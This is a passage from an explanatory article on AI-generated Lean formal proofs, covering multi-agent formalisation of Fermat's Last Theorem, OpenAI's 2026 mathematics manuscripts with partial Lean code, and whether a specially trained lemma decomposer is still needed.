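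The agents took their overall strategy from a published account of Andrew Wiles's proof and adapted some files from existing Lean projects. Their contribution was to split the argument into statements small enough to prove in Lean. Humans occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the theorem.

Anthropic repeated the project in November without Prove2Me or human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who shared their notes and progress in an ordinary database.

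This suggests that newer models need less specialised software, but the second team had a large head start. Its prompt listed 59 milestones along with the final theorem, and it also had the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The agents still had to split each milestone further, but they already had the top level of the decomposition. The model and the number of agents also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing Prove2Me.

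### The Lean proofs of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, reports that about 45% came with Lean code. The release could be important evidence about decomposition because it covers hundreds of new results rather than benchmark problems, but little is known about how OpenAI made the Lean proofs.

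OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Both statements are about the mathematical results, and the Lean code may have been produced differently. OpenAI's announcement promises more formalisations "as we obtain them", which suggests that at least some of the formalisation happened after the model had found the proofs. It does not mention whether the system had a separate stage for lemmas.

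The Lean files give only a hint. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and some of that code proves only intermediate results. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the manuscript's Corollary 5.4. Xena suggests that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalisations were complete.

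Either a system that formalised one lemma after another or a single agent working through the manuscript from the beginning could leave files like these if it stopped early. In both cases, the model that wrote the manuscript had already broken the proof into intermediate results in ordinary language, before anyone needed a Lean sketch. A formal proof usually has to split those results further.

Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that a typical paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations divides naturally into five or six parts that hardly depend on one another. Taylor uses Lean to check each part before building on it. In February 2026, using a general-purpose model to translate a paper into Lean was difficult and produced very poor code. By November it had become much easier, and more than a dozen people in Taylor's field had verified papers this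 way.

Some systems also write the proof and the Lean code together. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalised many of its recent results while still working on them, and appears to use the partial Lean proofs to test its ideas. An agent working this way may choose a lemma to test whether an approach works, and the lemma can be useful even if it never appears in the final proof.

### Is a trained decomposer still necessary?

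By the end of 2026, general-purpose models had written the largest Lean proof so far and nearly solved several benchmarks, all without a model trained specifically to propose lemmas. These results are the main argument that a trained decomposer is unnecessary. A developer who relies on a general model can also switch to a better one, while a trained decomposer may suit only the prover it was trained with. Better provers also have less need to split proofs into lemmas.

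The opposing argument is that people will always want to prove theorems whose proofs are too long for a single attempt, and mistakes in the plan matter more as proofs get longer. Suppose a plan has 59 milestones, as in Anthropic's second Fermat project, and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct. The whole plan is then correct only 55% of the time. If training raised each milestone's chance to 99.9%, that figure would rise to 94%. A small improvement in the choice of lemmas could therefore save a lot of work on a long proof.

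The saving would be smaller in practice, because agents can replace a false milestone when they find it. ShannonProver's decomposer revises its lemmas after failures, and the Fermat agents checked one another's statements. Such repairs take little work if an agent finds the mistake early, but a lot if thousands of later theorems depend on it.

The evidence from long proofs supports decomposition more strongly than it supports training a decomposer. Ma and colleagues' single agent and Anthropic's first team both failed on long proofs, and both projects succeeded after improving how they split and tracked the work. But in both projects a general model chose the lemmas. No published comparison on proofs of this length replaces that model with a trained decomposer while keeping the prover and budget the same.

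Training may still be worthwhile to reduce costs. Li and colleagues' swap test suggests that a small trained model can match a much larger one at proposing lemmas, at least for program verification. A developer could use the small model for the thousands of routine splits in a long proof and save the large model for difficult ones.

The success of general models also does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary for decomposition. Yao notes that recent training methods reward correct final answers and let a model learn its own way of reasoning. A general model could have learned to split problems during this training without being rewarded for lemmas. Anthropic's account of the Fermat project does not describe how its model learned to choose intermediate theorems, which leaves open whether that skill came from reinforcement learning, from reading human proofs or from both.
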